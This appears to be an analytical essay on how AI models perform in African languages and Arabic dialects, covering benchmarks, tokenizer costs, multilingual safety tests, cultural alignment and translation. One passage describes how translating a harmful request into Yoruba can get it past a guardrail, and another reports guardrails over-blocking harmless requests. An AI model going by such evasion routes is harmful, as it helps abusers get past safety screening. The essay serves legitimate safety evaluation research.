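Models' scores in Yoruba rose from near chance to near parity within a few years, and nothing suggests that a change in Nigerian language policy was responsible. Better models seem to need less text in each language, perhaps because they can apply what they learned in English. Policy may still help explain which languages catch up first, since Swahili and Yoruba both have some official status, but it does not determine how far behind a language has to stay.

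The improvement is smaller in cheaper models. Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 98.1% of its English score in Spanish but only 87.0% in Yoruba. A multiple-choice exam tests reading and reasoning but not writing, so a model that scores well in Yoruba may still write it badly. Writing was the main weakness in Sahara, and translation into African languages was also the hardest task for the somewhat newer models in the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026).

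Most African languages have no comparable scores. Swahili and Yoruba are the only sub-Saharan languages in either Anthropic's or Artificial Analysis's results. Even Hausa, one of the continent's largest languages, has had little attention. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports that no earlier study had systematically compared several current commercial models on both Hausa and Fongbe, a language of Benin. Sahara's public leaderboard excludes Claude, GPT and Gemini because its *Submission Guidelines* require models to be publicly available on the Hugging Face platform. Even if someone ran the newest models on the whole Sahara benchmark, the results for 472 of its languages would only show whether the models could name them.

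Arabic dialects are in a similar position. In 2023, Abdul-Mageed's group found that smaller models trained specifically on Arabic generally beat ChatGPT, and that both ChatGPT and GPT-4 handled dialects worse than Modern Standard Arabic. Those models are long out of date, and performance on dialects may well have caught up too. But Anthropic and Artificial Analysis each list Arabic as a single language, so a score of 99.6% does not show how well Claude understands a voice message in Moroccan Arabic.

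Exam scores also don't reflect the cost of the extra tokens that models use for African languages, whose text they split into more pieces than English. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o200k tokenizer produces about 1.4 times as many tokens for Hausa as for English, 1.9 times as many for Yoruba and 7.4 times as many for Amharic. Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer produces only 2.5 times as many for Amharic. Ethiopia's language policy is the same in both cases, so this part of the gap depends on how a company designs its software.

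## Who gains and who is harmed when AI works well in only some languages?

A weak model can fail a Hausa speaker in three ways. It may give her no useful help, so she misses out on something English speakers get. It may give her wrong or unsafe answers. Or it may answer in good Hausa but with an American outlook. Abdul-Mageed has said a lot about the first and third problems but less about unsafe answers, which other researchers have measured.

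### Missed help with health and education

Abdul-Mageed names health and education as areas where people lose out, but he does not estimate how much they lose. Exam results give a rough idea. Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, paid for translations of medical exam questions into African languages and tested several models on them. GPT-4o did best:

| Exam section | English (%) | Average of 11 African languages (%) |
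|---|---|---|
| College medicine | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| Clinical knowledge | 89.8 | 70.6 |
| Virology | 60.2 | 48.2 |

The averages hide large differences between languages. GPT-4o always did best in Afrikaans and worst in Bambara. On a reasoning test with two options per question, it scored 50.2% in Bambara, no better than guessing. Newer models have nearly closed the gap in Yoruba and Swahili, but we can infer little about Bambara from that.

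Alhanai and colleagues also describe a "rich-get-richer" effect that could explain how the gaps Abdul-Mageed warns about would widen. LLMs help English speakers most, and English speakers are often better off already. With that help, they write better text, which developers use to train better English models. This is plausible, but the researchers do not test it, and the rapid progress in Yoruba counts against it.

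Lack of internet access is also a barrier. By the same researchers' figures, about two-thirds of Africa's poor have none. A better Bambara model wouldn't help the Bambara speakers among them until they could get online. Language is the only barrier for people who have a connection but don't know a language that AI handles well.

### Wrong and unsafe answers

A bad answer can be worse than none, because people may act on it. Sometimes a model answers in the wrong variety of a language. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) reports that translations meant to be in Tunisian Arabic often came out closer to Modern Standard Arabic.

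Safety is harder to check, because few safety tests exist in African languages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, published in October 2026, asks which languages researchers should include in future ones. Its authors considered how much text each language has, how well models perform in it, how many people speak it, and whether any country where they live has a national AI policy. They also surveyed native speakers and local technologists, most of whom had trouble finding online material in their own languages. The authors sorted the languages into four groups:

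| Group | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Xhosa, Twi, Tunisian Arabic |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Tigrinya, Bambara, Moroccan Arabic |
| Foundational support needed | all others, roughly 2,000 | Tigré, Wolaytta |

A "ready" language is one in which researchers could test safety, whether or not models are safe in it. Northern and Southern Sotho are both "fully ready", yet when asked questions in Sotho, as in some other languages, GPT-4o often failed to reply in the same language. The report's scores measure ability rather than harm. For example, GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages.

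The ranking is a sensible guide to where to start, but it places the languages that models probably handle worst last. Developers could machine-translate English safety tests instead, but the authors warn that poor translations can leave problems undiscovered.

Two of the report's authors also helped to measure safety directly. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, used an AI model to write harmless and harmful requests set in particular African countries. They translated these into ten languages by machine and paid native speakers to check them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then scored the answers from 0 to 100:

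| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best model is almost as safe in African languages as in English, but the smaller models do far worse. OpenAI makes both the best model and the judge, so the judge may have favoured that model, though such bias matters less when comparing the model's own scores across languages.

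In many of the apparent refusals, the model had written something too garbled to help anyone. This makes a weak model look safer than it is, and the accidental protection could disappear if developers improved its Yoruba without improving its judgement.

Azime and colleagues also tested guardrails, which are separate programs that screen messages for harmful content. In African languages, some missed harmful requests and others blocked harmless ones. Blocking harmless requests mostly hurts the people who speak the language, while missing harmful ones can hurt anyone. For example, a fraudster in London could translate a request into Yoruba to get it past the guardrail.

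Two other tests found smaller gaps. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 in five other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. With only 75 English requests, the true English rate could be as high as about 5%, compared with the 9.3% observed in the other languages.

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report a joint test of two older models by government AI safety bodies. Results in all ten languages were within about 10–15% of the English results. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a user's choice of model could matter more than her language. English was not always the safest language, since both models did worse on privacy in English than in their best other language.

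### Whose values should AI follow?

In his Alexandria slides, Abdul-Mageed asks "What to Align to?" and cites Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023). For *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, they gave an Anthropic model 2,556 multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys. They compared the probability the model gave each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it:

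similarity = 1 − √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M))

Here P is the model's set of probabilities, Q is the country's, and M is the average of the two. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The researchers averaged the similarity over all questions.

One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and about 83% of Russians chose it. The model was closer to the Americans than to the Russians, but not very close to either. If these were the only two answers, its similarity would be about 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia, on a scale from 0 to 1.

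Overall, the model's answers were closest to opinions in the countries on Abdul-Mageed's slide and in some South American countries. Because the slide leaves out South America, the pattern looks more Western than it was.

Most important for his argument, asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to the opinions of people who mainly speak those languages. Asking it to answer as a Russian brought its answers closer to Russian opinion, but it sometimes relied on stereotypes. For example, it gave a probability of 73.9% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which only about 31% of Russians chose.

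Research by Durmus and colleagues in 2023 suggests that a model could write perfect Hausa and still give answers that reflect an American outlook. This supports Abdul-Mageed's view that developers should model culture as well as language. But the researchers tested only one model, trained mostly on English text, and newer models may behave differently.

It is also unclear whether AI should match the average opinion in a country. One survey question is whether men make better business executives than women. In a country where most people think so, a model that gave the same answer would match local opinion but be worse for local women.

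### Palm: data written by Arabic speakers

His group's most direct work on culture is *Palm* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025), a collection of questions and instructions with example answers. Forty-four native speakers of Arabic, including Abdul-Mageed, built it over a year. They wanted to avoid translated data, which can carry foreign assumptions. *Palm* cites an Arabic model trained on text translated from English that suggested having a beer after prayer.

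Palm has 17,411 pairs covering all 22 Arab countries and 20 topics, such as food, proverbs and local history. Most are in Modern Standard Arabic, and 4,211 are in one of ten dialects. Half of the countries account for only about 8% of the data. The team had local members in only 15 countries and relied on people from neighbouring countries for the other seven, including Iraq and Libya.

When the team tested models on part of the collection, the clearest result was that the models answered messages written in dialect in Modern Standard Arabic about 90% of the time. This is a problem for anyone who had too little schooling to read Standard Arabic comfortably. It is not always a mistake, though, since many Arabic speakers would expect a written explanation in the standard variety.

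Three models also graded the answers for correctness on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, with median scores above 6, and they often scored above 7 on questions in dialect. Human graders were harsher, giving Claude's dialect answers an average of 6.23 for Morocco, 4.65 for Syria, 4.28 for Yemen and 4.15 for Egypt. They graded only 20 examples per country, so the differences between countries may be due to chance, but the model graders' scores for dialect may well have been too high.

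Palm mostly tests whether a model knows about a culture, such as what people eat at a celebration. It does not test whether the model shares the opinions of people in that culture, which Durmus and colleagues measured. Cultural knowledge is easier to defend as a goal because a model can explain a custom without endorsing it.

### Why efficiency is part of access

In the abstract of his KAUST talk, Abdul-Mageed calls efficiency a "first-class scientific objective", because cheaper models can reach more people. A small enough model can also run on a phone without an internet connection. Low costs matter even more for African languages, because text in them takes more tokens.

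But small models are often the worst at these languages. In the AfriGuard results, Llama 3.1 8B, the cheapest to run of the four models in the table, scored 32.2 for safety in African languages. Making AI cheaper could therefore leave poorer users with the least safe version. Abdul-Mageed proposes developing training methods that cut costs without reducing ability.

There is some evidence that small models can handle narrow tasks in low-resource languages. Azime and colleagues trained a small guardrail for African languages that performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. But the guardrail only sorts requests, which is much easier than answering a medical question well in Wolof.

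### Why not translate everything through English?

A critic could say that none of this requires AI in every language, because software could translate a question into English, pass it to a good model, and translate the answer back. Alhanai and colleagues note that this makes sense only if the two translations together introduce fewer errors than the model would make in the original language. They found that models did not always do significantly worse on machine-translated questions than when working directly in an African language, and concluded that some uses may not need a model in the local language.

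That is a fair point about factual questions. But their tests were multiple choice, so nobody had to translate a long answer back, which is usually the harder direction.

Translating questions into English first also helps in some languages that models handle very poorly. *BYOL* (2026) covers Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada. Models' exam accuracy fell by more than 50% when the questions were in Inuktitut instead of English. Translation improved the results by 14.6% for GPT-4o and 11.5% for GPT-5, but both still did much worse than in English.

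Good translation also needs the kind of data that these languages lack. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) tested Google Translate using chrF++, a measure similar to BLEU, and reported scores of 75.81 for Swahili, 31.48 for Twi and 21.05 for Yoruba. Google Translate did not support some of the other languages at all. Of these languages, translation works best for Swahili, but Swahili speakers need it least because the best models now handle their language well directly.

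Tone is harder to measure. Annotators working with Vij and colleagues noted that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided a direct "no", which would seem impolite, so an English refusal translated word for word could sound rude. Models also tend to drift from Tunisian towards standard Arabic, which may make a friendly message sound like an official notice.

Meaning can also depend on culture. Alhanai and colleagues had two people per language judge translated reasoning questions. In about a fifth of cases, the translation was understandable, but at least one judge would not call the question normal in their culture. After adjusting for how odd the questions were in English, GPT-4o scored about 3 points higher on the culturally normal ones. The effect was small on this test of pronouns and names, but it could matter more in advice about marriage or grief.

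Translation is a reasonable stopgap for factual questions in languages with good translation software. It does not address Abdul-Mageed's complaint about values, because the model would still process the question in English.

### Can inclusion do harm?

Better language technology can also harm the people it is meant to help. Software that transcribes a call to a clinic can also transcribe a tapped one. Speakers of a language that a government's software can't process have some protection from mass surveillance, and a good model would remove that protection.

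To address this risk, Adebara and Abdul-Mageed call for consent and data sovereignty, and want anyone who collects data to protect privacy and respect the community's wishes. They also call for data literacy, so that people understand what they are agreeing to, and say that careful handling of data reduces physical and financial risks.

These safeguards work better against careless collection than against surveillance. A speaker who agrees to be recorded can't consent for everyone else who speaks her language, yet a system trained on her recordings could be used on all of them. Following the community's wishes would address this better, but Adebara and Abdul-Mageed do not say who represents a community of several million people, or what happens if its members disagree. The community also can't easily take back a dataset once it is public.

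Their warning against extractive practices raises the separate question of what contributors get in return. Palm credits all 44 as authors. But it makes its training data public, so companies may benefit without paying them, depending on the licence.

Being credited for work does not guarantee control over it either. Kenyan staff annotated the Swahili answers in the joint safety test, wrote the analysis and were named as co-authors. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still classes their role as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya did not choose the models or decide what to measure. By that standard, a fair project would have to give communities a say in its design as well as credit for their work.
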